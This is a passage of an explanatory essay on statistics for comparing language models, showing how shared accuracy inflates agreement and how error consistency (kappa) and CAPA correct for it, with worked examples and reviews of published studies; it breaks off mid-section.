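# The capability confound in measuring agreement between language models' values and judgments

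## Why do two capable models agree even when nothing links them?

Competent language models agree partly because they are competent. Researchers often compare models by asking them the same questions and counting how often their answers match, but this count mixes agreement due to competence with any that comes from shared values. The answers match a good deal on moral and evaluative questions, and several writers infer, perhaps rightly, that the companies' similar training methods have given the models the same values.

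In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) attribute the uniformity of models' values to "alignment processes", meaning the training by which companies fit a model's behaviour to human wishes. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used two language models to write possible courses of action for each. From these they built 15,000 questions with four options, each expressing a different value from a standard list of ten (security, benevolence, power and so on). Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions. The researchers calculated how often each model chose each value, then correlated these ten-number profiles. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, while pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

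Those correlations are a little less striking than they look. Two models can choose benevolence equally often but on different questions, so a correlation of 1.00 between their profiles does not mean that they gave the same answers. Each person also answered only about 110 questions, while every model answered thousands, so the human profiles would vary more by chance, even among people who think alike. The average human profile correlated with the models' at 0.99, which is what one would see if companies had trained their models towards ordinary human values, or if the models were just good at spotting the option that most people find sensible.

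Other papers also find that models agree, but they suggest different causes. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ethical judgments of models from eight companies as broadly convergent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' preferences grow more alike as their scores on a test of general knowledge rise, and suggests overlapping training text as the cause. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models rated transcripts of classroom teaching, and their ratings correlated more with one another than with those of expert observers. The paper suggests that this is because the models share a training objective and learn from similar internet text. By contrast, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) documents differences between models in their judgments of 116 moral vignettes, although most of the models favoured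 care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more than an American sample did.

### Raw agreement and answer keys

All these explanations involve some part of the *training pipeline*, which is the data, methods and feedback a company uses to make a model. The pipeline runs from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, to the last round of tuning. *Pipeline-driven convergence* is the similarity that similar or shared pipelines produce between models. The simplest evidence for it is *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, with no correction. Two models that match on 91 of 100 questions have a raw agreement of 91%.

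Some questions have an *answer key*, the set of answers that a benchmark (a standard test for models) counts as correct. A model's *accuracy* is the share of these questions on which its answer matches the key. *Capability* is a model's general competence, which researchers usually estimate from its scores on many tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Moral questions can have an answer key too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) drew 500 items from ETHICS, an existing collection of short moral scenarios, and asked three people to label each one, judging for example whether an action was wrong or an excuse reasonable. The majority label served as the key. The researchers call this key a point of comparison, not the moral truth, but models can still score well or badly against it.

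For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote 100 moral scenarios with no answer key, including trolley problems and disputes over current policy, and recorded only whether models from five companies reached the same yes-or-no verdict. When the models answered without extended reasoning, all five agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, which are mostly cases that moral philosophers also dispute, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. Raw agreement across all 100 scenarios was therefore about 90%. Nobody can calculate how much of that agreement competence alone would have produced, because accuracy is undefined without an answer key. The calculation below works only for questions that have one.

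### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose two models both answer that it is wrong for a nurse to sell a patient's painkillers. Their capability could explain the agreement. Each model understood the sentence, had learned what people generally think about stealing from the sick, and gave the answer in the answer key. The models would agree even if their makers had used quite different data and methods, because there is one correct answer and both models found it.

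The other way two models can come to agree is through similar training. Perhaps both companies hired similar people to rate their models' replies, and those people rewarded moral disapproval, so both models now lean towards calling things wrong. This lean happens to produce the right answer in the nurse scenario, but it may lead both models to the same wrong answer in a scenario where someone borrows a colleague's stapler without asking.

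Raw agreement adds the two together, scoring one point when the models match on the nurse and one when they match on the stapler, so the total does not show how many points came from each source. The *capability confound* is the part of the agreement that arises because both models are competent, which a reader can mistake for shared values or shared training. The two sources are harder to separate in practice than in the example, because the pipeline also makes a model capable. Their effects still differ, since capability alone makes models match on questions they get right, while a common lean also makes them match on mistakes.

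### Expected agreement

For questions with an answer key, one can find the size of the confound by calculating how often two models would agree if they had nothing in common except that each is often right. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) sets out this calculation to test whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures.

Write p1 for the accuracy of one model and p2 for the accuracy of the other. Assume that their successes are independent, in the sense that knowing whether one model got a question right is no help in guessing whether the other did. Take questions with two options. The models are both right on a share p1·p2 of the questions, and there they give the same answer. They are both wrong on a share (1−p1)(1−p2), and there they give the same answer as well, because only one wrong answer is available. On the remaining questions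 one is right and the other wrong, so they differ. The *expected agreement* is therefore

p1·p2 + (1−p1)(1−p2).

For two models at 90%, this is 81% from being right together and 1% from being wrong together, or 82%.

With more than two options, models that are both wrong can be wrong in different ways. If a question has k options, k−1 of them are wrong. Once one model has landed on a wrong option, the other, if it is also wrong and its errors fall evenly over the wrong options, lands on the same one with probability 1/(k−1). The expected agreement becomes

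p1·p2 + (1−p1)(1−p2)/(k−1),

and with k = 2 this reduces to the earlier formula. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a version of it that replaces accuracy with the average probability a model gives to the correct option.

| Accuracy of both models | Expected agreement, two options | Expected agreement, four options | Lowest possible agreement |
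|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 58% | 52% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% | about 81% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.5% | about 90% | 90% |

These numbers are usually called agreement "by chance", which misleadingly suggests guessing. Two models that are each 95% accurate are hardly guessing. They agree because both get most questions right, and chance affects only whether their few errors fall on the same questions.

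The assumption that errors fall evenly across the wrong options is false for most tests, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Goel and colleagues adopt it because multiple-choice options can appear in any order, so the popularity of "option B" can't be meaningfully measured across questions. The assumption hardly matters for capable models. Two models with 90% accuracy are both wrong on only 1% of the questions, and even if they chose the same wrong option every time, expected agreement with four options would rise only from about 81% to 82%. The same change would matter a great deal for two models with 50% accuracy, raising their expected agreement from 33% to 50%.

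Independence is the less plausible assumption. Real tests contain both easy and hard questions, and models that share nothing else will tend to get the easy ones right together. The table is a baseline for comparison, and agreement between real models could exceed it for mundane reasons such as this.

The standard agreement statistics do not remove the agreement that comes from accuracy. Fleiss' kappa, which Machidon and colleagues report, and the related Krippendorff's alpha, which Madur reports, subtract only the agreement expected if models gave each answer at its usual rate without looking at the questions. Suppose a test has two options, "wrong" and "not wrong", each correct half the time. Blind answering at those rates gives 50% agreement. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of the questions, which is 32 of the 50 points available above the blind baseline.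 Their kappa is therefore 0.64, even though accuracy is all they have in common. Goel and colleagues list kappas of this kind, along with plain percentage agreement, among the measures that do not adjust for accuracy. Error consistency, the score that Geirhos and colleagues proposed, does adjust for it.

### The floor under agreement

The expected agreement rests on assumptions that one can dispute. There is also a lower limit that rests on almost none.

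If two models both answer a question correctly, they give the same answer. So they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. One model is wrong on a share 1−p1 of the questions and the other on a share 1−p2, and the questions on which at least one is wrong cannot come to more than the sum of these, which is 2−p1−p2. The models must agree on everything else, that is, on at least

p1 + p2 − 1

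of the questions. The argument needs only one correct answer per question. It does not need independence, and it holds for any number of options. (If the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, the formula gives a negative number and the floor is simply zero.)

Two models that each score 95% on the same ethics benchmark must agree on at least 90% of its questions. This is true even if one company trained its model to care only about consequences, another trained its model to care only about duties, and the two models disagree elsewhere. If the benchmark has 500 questions, each model misses 25, so there are at most 50 questions that at least one model missed. Only those questions can provide evidence of a link between the models.

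A difference in accuracy also caps how often two models can agree. They must disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, and the share of questions where this happens is at least the difference between their accuracies. A model at 95% accuracy and a model at 60% can therefore agree on between 55% and 65% of the questions. The similarity of their values can change agreement only within that range.

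The three strongest models that Machidon and colleagues tested, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, matched the human majority on between 88.3% and 88.9% of the items. Each item has two options, so independent models with these accuracies would agree with each other on about 80% of items, and no three models with these accuracies could average less than about 77%. The observed average was 91.2%. Only the 11 or so points above the 80% expected from accuracy alone need further explanation, so the raw figure overstates the evidence for a common moral outlook.

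### What a rising chart can show

Suppose the average accuracy on a two-option test is 70% in an early generation of models, 90% in the next and 95% in the latest. If the models answer independently throughout, their raw agreement rises from 58% to 82% to 90.5%. On a chart, this looks like steady convergence, but the rise comes entirely from the models getting better at the test.

Raw agreement can rise even as the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain shrinks. Suppose two models with 70% accuracy agree on 75% of the questions, which is 17 points more than independence predicts. Their successors, with 95% accuracy, agree on 92%. That is 17 points higher than before, but only 1.5 points more than independence predicts.

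A grid that shows how often each pair of models agrees, with the models ordered by accuracy, misleads in a similar way. On a two-option test, two independent models at 60% accuracy agree on 52% of the questions, a 60% model and a 95% model agree on 59%, and two 95% models agree on 90.5%. The strong models therefore appear as a bright block in one corner even though nothing links them. *Utility Engineering* contains a grid that looks roughly like this. Its entries compare preferences, which have no answer key, so the formulas above neither explain the block nor rule out shared values as its cause. A separate argument is needed to show how competence could affect preferences.

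When questions have an answer key, it is easy to find data in which agreement depends on accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models, each in two modes, read the direction of symbols like those on an optician's chart. Across the eight combinations, accuracy had a correlation of 0.998 with how often the answers matched the most common answer in the whole pool. One model was right on 97.0% of the symbols and matched the consensus on 97.2%, while another was right on 43.0% and matched it on 44.2%. The higher agreement among the better readers reflects their accuracy rather than shared values. The models also shared a tendency to answer "right". On one chart every symbol did point right, so this tendency produced correct answers and could be mistaken for competence.

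Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show the pattern in a much larger collection of models and note that accurate models will agree on many questions simply because both are right. They took 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option general-knowledge questions from HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard, and estimated how each pair's raw agreement varies with the models' accuracies and whether the same company made them. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement is about 17 percentage points higher. Having the same maker adds 1.2 points. Accuracy and maker together account for 86.5% of the variation in agreement between pairs, though part of this is unavoidable because two models' accuracies limit how low or high their agreement can be.

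Accuracy matters less, relative to a shared maker or architecture, in their other large collection, 349 models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. There a common maker adds about 5 points and a common underlying architecture about 6, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy adds only about 2.5, plus a further increase when both are strong. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues drew this sample from the 500 most accurate entries, which narrows the range of accuracy, and that many of the entries are adaptations of one another. How much of the raw agreement accuracy explains depends on which models and questions are in the sample, so it has to be estimated for each dataset.

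The problem is worst on tasks where models score highest. Geirhos and colleagues required that neither system in a comparison be perfect or merely guessing. People and networks both scored about 96% on ordinary photographs, so the researchers relied mainly on outlines, silhouettes and doctored images, which were harder. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 95% is poorly suited to finding common values, even if it measures progress well.

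Models may still have converged. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Evenly spread errors would match only a third of the time, and shared correct answers cannot explain the difference. The most unusual pair Kim and colleagues found there was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. Independent models of that accuracy would agree on about 62% of four-option questions, but these two agreed on more than 99%, which makes the link easy to see. If both had scored 99%, independent models would have agreed on 98% of questions, and the same link would have raised agreement by barely two percentage points.

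## How does error consistency remove the agreement that accuracy produces?

*Error consistency*, a score proposed by Geirhos and colleagues, takes the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies alone would produce and divides it by the largest such excess possible. That maximum depends on accuracy. If two models answer two-option questions and are always right or wrong together, the excess is about two percentage points when both are 99% accurate and fifty when both are 50% accurate. The same excess in percentage points can therefore be trivial for one pair of models and nearly the maximum for another. The score works for any two systems that have answered the same questions, provided there is an answer key.

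### From right and wrong answers to κ

Error consistency uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, not which wrong answer a system gave. CAPA, a later metric, includes that information. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of questions that both systems got right or both got wrong. On two-option questions, it equals raw agreement. With more options it can be higher, because two different wrong answers count as a match.

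The expected overlap, c_exp, is given by the two-option formula for expected agreement, p1·p2 + (1−p1)(1−p2). Because only right and wrong matter here, it holds for any number of options. The excess is c_obs − c_exp. Overlap cannot exceed 1, so the excess cannot exceed 1 − c_exp, and dividing one by the other gives

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means that the two systems are both right or both wrong as often as independent systems with their accuracies would be. A positive κ means that this happens more often, and at the maximum of 1 it happens on every question. A negative κ means that one system tends to succeed where the other fails.

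Error consistency uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, which is closely related to the kappas that do not remove the agreement accuracy produces. But it applies the formula to whether each answer is right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves. For two independent models with 90% accuracy, kappa is 0.64 when calculated from the answers and 0 when calculated from the right and wrong marks.

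### Two pairs on 100 questions

| | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 90% and 85% | 60% and 55% |
| Both right | 80 | 43 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 28 |
| Only one right | 15 | 29 |
| Observed overlap | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Expected overlap | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| κ | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The models in pair one match on 14 more questions than those in pair two, but they are less similar after correcting for accuracy. Their agreement exceeds the overlap expected from their accuracies by 7 of a possible 22 points (32%), compared with 20 of a possible 49 (41%) for pair two.

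Independent models with pair one's accuracies would both be right on 76.5 questions and both wrong on 1.5, on average. The actual pair has 3.5 more of each, and in pair two the surplus is 10 of each. The two surpluses are always equal because, with the accuracies fixed, every extra question that both models miss means one more that both get right. So κ counts shared successes as well as shared errors, but the successes add no information once the accuracies and shared errors are known.

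*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the size of κ in terms of copying. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and the second copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the questions and works independently on the rest. Their overlap is then c + (1−c)·c_exp, so the formula gives κ = c. A κ of 0.4 is the value we would see if one model had copied the other on 40% of the questions, though no copying need have happened.

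When two models differ in accuracy, the share of copied results that corresponds to a given κ depends on which model copies the other. Under Klein and colleagues' formula, pair one's κ of 0.32 corresponds to the weaker model copying 39% of the stronger model's results, or to the stronger copying 27% of the weaker's. For pair two, the share is between 40% and 42% whichever model copies.

Dividing the excess agreement by the largest excess possible can reverse a conclusion. The two models with 70% accuracy that agreed on 75% of the questions had an excess of 17 points and a κ of 0.40. If their successors have 95% accuracy and agree on 95% of the questions, the excess falls to 4.5 points but κ rises to 0.47. κ is the better measure of whether two models have the same blind spots, because the excess in points must shrink as errors become rare. Someone who wants one model to catch the other's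 mistakes may care more about the total number of errors they share, which is lower for the successors.

### Networks and people looking at the same pictures

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared models with independent ones before the error consistency score existed. The researchers took 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and calculated the overlap for all 2,145 pairs. It averaged 0.85, where independence predicts 0.62. They wanted to explain why researchers could test on the same images for years without being misled. If most models make the same mistakes, testing many of them is not so different from testing a few. They did not turn the excess overlap into a score, but applying the formula for κ to their two averages gives about 0.6.

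Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard networks, all trained on ImageNet, with human observers who had seen the same images in earlier experiments. The observers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. There were four kinds of image:

- ordinary colour photographs (two observers);
- silhouettes, with the object's outline filled in black (ten observers, 160 images);
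- line drawings made with an edge detector (ten observers, 160 images);
- "cue conflict" images, which have the shape of one object and the surface texture of another (ten observers, 1,280 images).

On all three kinds of altered image, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were, though less accurate. On silhouettes, people were right about 75% of the time. The paper's text gives 54% for the networks, but the accuracies in its appendix average 45%. With either figure, accuracy alone would produce more overlap among people (about 63%) than among networks (about 50%), so something else must explain the networks' higher consistency.

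Differences in design had little effect on error consistency. The most consistent pair, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 (κ = 0.793), come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with the ordinary ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images. CORnet-S's average κ with people was 0.066, while people averaged 0.331 with one another.

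The networks may fail on the same pictures because they all learned from the same photographs, or because some pictures are hard for any network, whatever it learned from. κ does not distinguish between these explanations.

The κ between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and cue-conflict images, where networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had no higher κ than AlexNet, a network from 2012. The more accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes but less consistent on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

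### How a gap in accuracy limits κ

That conclusion may well be right, but the near-zero scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. A gap in accuracy caps the overlap just as it caps raw agreement, at 1 − |p1−p2|, so κ is at most

(1 − |p1−p2| − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

If one model is 95% accurate and another is 60% accurate, κ can only lie between about −0.10 and 0.15. Geirhos and colleagues derive such bounds. On the cue-conflict images, people were right 78% of the time and the networks 18%, which limits κ to at most about 0.12. On line drawings, the accuracies were 87% and 23%, and the limit is about 0.08. Scores near zero were therefore largely unavoidable on both. ResNet-50's average κ of 0.068 with people on cue-conflict images is more than half the maximum possible at its accuracy. On silhouettes, where the accuracy gap was much smaller, κ could have reached about 0.42.

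The networks' low accuracy on cue-conflict images is itself a sign that they used a different strategy from people. The correct answers for these images are defined by shape, and the networks mostly classified by texture. The accuracies alone show this, so κ adds little. A network that classified by shape in 81% of its decisions had a κ of 0.195 with people, compared with about 0.07 for networks that did so in about 21%. Classifying by shape would also have raised its accuracy, so part of the increase may come from a looser limit on κ.

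Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, argue that error consistency depends too much on accuracy, and they propose a measure that uses internal activity instead of answers. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they find the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two, then measure how far each image falls toward one category or the other along that direction. They do the same with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, then correlate these values image by image. The two monkeys correlated with each other at about 0.57, and networks correlated with one another about as strongly. The correlation between monkeys and networks averaged 0.29 across 43 networks.

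So the gap between networks and brains still appears with a different method, but the finding that networks are more alike than brains are does not hold. The later study used a different species and compared something different, so it is not an exact replication of the 2020 experiment.

Newer models have removed much of the accuracy gap. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of recent vision models on distorted images, still reports κ between models and people of only 0.15 to 0.45. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on half of the original silhouettes. People were right on 72% of these images and had an average κ of 0.489 with one another. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four reached the human level of consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.589, with an accuracy of 77.5%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, was slightly more accurate,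 at 81%, but had a κ of only 0.329.

With accuracies this close, the gap no longer forces κ down, so a low score is better evidence of a real difference in where the errors fall. However, the test used only 80 images. The simpler networks also answered through a small classifier that Athreya and Malladi fitted on the other half of the silhouettes, so those networks' scores are not directly comparable with the scores from 2020.

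### Too few errors, or too many guesses

κ becomes unstable when errors are rare, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Take two models with 97% accuracy on 200 questions. Each makes six errors, and the expected overlap is 0.9418.

| Errors the two models share | Observed overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Each shared error adds about 0.17 to κ. One ambiguous question, or one mistake in the answer key that marks both models wrong for answering correctly, is enough to make two apparently unrelated models look mildly similar. Two independent models with six errors each would share at least one error about one time in six.

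Perfect scores are an even bigger problem. If only one model makes no errors, κ is 0 however many errors the other makes, as Klein and colleagues prove, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that the models err independently. If both models are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

At the other extreme, a system that is guessing makes random errors, which match another system's errors only by chance. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined people's answers to photographs under 65 kinds and degrees of distortion. In 11 of these conditions, people did not do detectably better than chance. Under the most severe distortions, κ between one person and another was far lower than under milder ones, but that is no reason to think these people had stopped seeing in similar ways. Xu and colleagues therefore group images by how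 hard people find them and compare models with people only within each group. In the groups where people could still recognise the objects, no model they tested was nearly as consistent with people as people were with one another.

### How many questions does a reliable κ need?

A κ from a limited number of questions is an estimate, and two independent systems could produce a nonzero κ by luck. To account for this, Geirhos and colleagues simulated about 88 million pairs of independent systems across the whole range of accuracies, calculated κ for each, and recorded the range that held the middle 95% of the results. A measured κ outside that range is unlikely to be luck. For the two worked pairs, independent models with the same accuracies would score above 0.2 on 100 questions less than one time in twenty, so both pairs show a real link.

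The measured κ may also differ from the true one, which matters when ranking pairs. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. For the 100 questions here, that means drawing 100 at random, allowing repeats, recalculating κ, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values gives the margin of uncertainty. A standard formula gives similar margins without resampling, about ±0.26 for pair one and ±0.18 for pair two. Pair one's κ of 0.32 could therefore be anything from 0.06 to 0.58, and its ranking below pair two, at 0.41, could easily be due to chance. It would take more than 1,200 questions, answered in the same proportions, to distinguish the difference from chance.

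Published rankings have the same problem. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results of a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and others, which compared 52 networks with people on distorted images. People were still more consistent with one another than any network was with them, but each network's margin of error overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the ten networks most consistent with people could have been the second best.

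They advise using at least 1,000 questions per system and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Margins of error are wide when accuracy is near 100%. With few questions, bootstrapping also tends to underestimate κ, because some of the random draws contain no errors by one of the models and so score 0. Language models can answer 1,000 questions more easily than people can, since they don't get tired, but the accuracy requirement is hard to meet on benchmarks that the leading models answer almost perfectly. Machidon and colleagues used only 500 ethics items, and their best models, at about 88% accuracy, were close to the 90% limit.

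### Do shared errors mean a shared strategy?

Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same list, so nobody could tell them apart from their output. Two models might likewise fail the same question for different reasons, one because it misread a negation and the other because it lacked a fact.

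The claim that a shared strategy requires consistent errors also needs qualification. If a model answers partly by chance, two runs of it can give different answers to some questions, and κ between them may be well below 1 even though the strategy is identical. On Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, κ between individual human observers ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and few would say that the pair at 0.15 used different kinds of vision. A low κ is evidence against a shared strategy only if each system is much more consistent with itself than with the other, and if their accuracies would have allowed a higher κ.

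A κ reliably above zero means that something links the two systems' errors. Geirhos and colleagues compare it to a correlation, which points to some common influence but need not mean that one thing causes the other. For two language models, that influence could be the same training text, similar feedback from human raters, or just questions that any model would find hard.

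## Do language models still agree more as they improve once accuracy is removed?

Two large studies of models from 2024 or earlier found that more capable models make more similar mistakes on tests of knowledge and reasoning, even after a correction for accuracy. Neither study used error consistency (κ) as its main measure, because it ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and get the same 50 right and the same 50 wrong, but never choose the same wrong option. Their κ is 1, the same as for two identical models, although they give different answers to half the questions. The score therefore leaves out useful evidence, since frequent matches between wrong answers suggest that something links the models.

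### Two ways to count wrong answers

Kim and colleagues look only at the questions that both models missed and calculate the share on which the two chose the same wrong option, so shared correct answers cannot raise this rate. But the rate does not measure how often the models miss the same questions. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both wrong on about 1% of questions. If they happened to choose the same option on all of those, their rate would be 100%, even though each model correctly answered nine in ten of the questions the other missed.

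*CAPA*, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, takes account of both things. Goel and colleagues kept the form of error consistency,

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

and redefined the two quantities in it.

The observed agreement, c_obs, uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of just its top answer. For a single question with options A, B and C, it is

p1(A)·p2(A) + p1(B)·p2(B) + p1(C)·p2(C),

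where p1(A) is the probability that the first model gives to option A, and so on. If one model gives the options 70%, 20% and 10%, and the other gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the sum is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. This is how often the two would match if each drew its answer at random with those probabilities. Averaging over all questions gives c_obs. The answer key plays no part in this step, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

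The key comes in with the expected agreement. Write m1 and m2 for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Then

c_exp = m1·m2 + (1−m1)(1−m2)·a.

This is the earlier formula for expected agreement, with average probabilities in place of accuracies. The factor a is the chance that two independent wrong answers match. It equals 1/(k−1) if every question has k options, or the average of 1/(k−1) across questions if the number of options varies.

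Researchers who have only the models' answers can assign each answer a probability of 1. Then c_obs is raw agreement, and m1 and m2 are the two models' accuracies. On two-option questions, this version gives the same value as error consistency.

### Six questions, five scores

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) shows how far these measures can diverge with an example in which two models answer six questions, each with the options 0, 1 and 2.

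| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both models are right on the first five questions. Both are wrong on the sixth, with different answers.

| Measure | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.83 | none | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa on the answers | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
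| Error consistency | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CAPA with certain answers | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Error consistency is perfect because the models are right together five times and wrong together once. The rate of identical wrong answers is zero because the only shared mistake took two different forms. CAPA lies in between. It counts the sixth question as a disagreement, but it also registers that the two errors fell on the same question. Independent models with these accuracies would both be right on about 4.2 of the six questions, and these two were both right on five. (Mishra and colleagues give a CAPA of 0.45, because they use a version of the formula for open-ended questions, in which independent wrong answers never match.)

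Cohen's kappa is high because it corrects for how often each model answers 0, 1 or 2, but not for accuracy. Suppose the correct answers had been 1, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2. Both models would be wrong on all six questions and would make the same mistake on five. Kappa would still be 0.71, but CAPA would rise from 0.43 to 0.67, because five identical mistakes are less likely to happen by chance than five shared correct answers.

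Kappa also depends on the order of the options. Reordering them so that model A's choices fell equally often on 0, 1 and 2 would give a kappa of 0.75, even though neither model's answers had changed.

### When unsure models look different

Because CAPA uses the probabilities models give to answers, it also depends on how confident the models are. A model that gets three quarters of its two-option questions right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% has a CAPA of only 0.30 with an exact copy of itself. If it gave its chosen answer 99%, its CAPA would be 0.95. If the chosen answers were treated as certain, CAPA would be 1 in both cases.

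Mishra and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which two models both choose the correct option on all three questions and still have a CAPA of −0.13. Each model gives the correct option a probability of only 50% and puts most of the rest on a wrong option to which the other gives little probability.

Goel and colleagues want CAPA to rate two models as more similar when both are nearly certain of an answer than when both only lean towards it. CAPA can therefore rise because models have become more confident, even if their answers are no more alike, so a trend in CAPA needs checking against a version that uses only the answers.

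### Identical mistakes on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of models in their two large collections chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% among the 349 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Most of the 12,032 questions there have ten options, and errors spread evenly across the wrong options would match 12.7% of the time. On HELM, the rate was about 60%, nearly double the baseline for evenly spread errors. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded its baseline, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

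They then used a regression to estimate how the rate varies with the characteristics of a pair. The coefficients for the two models' accuracies are 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points per standard deviation on Hugging Face, and 5.5 and 5.4 on HELM. The coefficient for the product of the two accuracies is 2.3 points on Hugging Face and 2.6 on HELM. This product term raises the estimate when both models are above average in accuracy or both are below, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. Adding these terms up gives the last three rows below.

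| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not included |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both one standard deviation less accurate | −0.4 | −8.3 |
| One more accurate, one less | about −2.3 | about −2.6 |

Each number is the estimated difference when the other characteristics in its regression stay the same, but the two regressions include different characteristics. On HELM, Kim and colleagues could include only the company and the accuracies, because many companies keep the details of their models private, so the 13.6 points may include effects of size or design. The 5.0-point estimate from Hugging Face also accounts for each model's size and generation, the difference in size between the two models, and whether either was a "mixture of experts", a design that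 uses only part of the network at a time.

Two models count as having the "same architecture" if their files name the same type of network. This is a broad category. The Llama type, for example, includes Meta's own models, many people's adaptations of them, and models from DeepSeek and the Falcon developers. Some pairs with the same architecture derive from the same earlier model, while others share little beyond the design. This does not settle whether the same-company figure measures an effect of training.

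The same accuracy trend is much weaker on Hugging Face, where two below-average models share wrong answers nearly as often as two average ones. It disappears there when the researchers include every question that at least one model missed. By that measure, pairs of strong models and pairs of weak models both match about 2 points more than average. On HELM, strong pairs are still 8 points ahead.

I would not take the flat Hugging Face result as strong evidence against a trend, though.

 

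The measure is lower for more accurate models, even when their errors are independent. If two independent models are each 50% accurate, both are wrong on a third of the questions that at least one of them misses. If each is 80% accurate, both are wrong on a ninth of them. So as models improve, their errors could become more closely linked without the measure rising.

The reported p-values, nearly all below 0.001, are also weaker evidence than they appear. The 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 pairs. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent, which makes its margins of error too narrow. The accuracy effect on HELM is large enough to hold up with much wider margins, but the 2.2-point effect for models from the same company is less certain.

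In a third dataset, which comes closer to testing judgment, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted their own hand ratings from the models' ratings, then correlated the remainders. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies, and about 0.74 when both models tracked the human ratings unusually well. Part of this correlation is an artefact, because subtracting the same human ratings from two models' ratings makes the remainders correlate. The artefact would produce a correlation of roughly 0.2 between unrelated models that tracked the human ratings as well as these did on average. It shrinks as models get better at the task, so it cannot explain why the better models were more alike.

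### CAPA across five bands of accuracy

Goel and colleagues collected 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and from 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The 11,828 MMLU-Pro questions cover 14 subjects and have up to ten options each. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its band.

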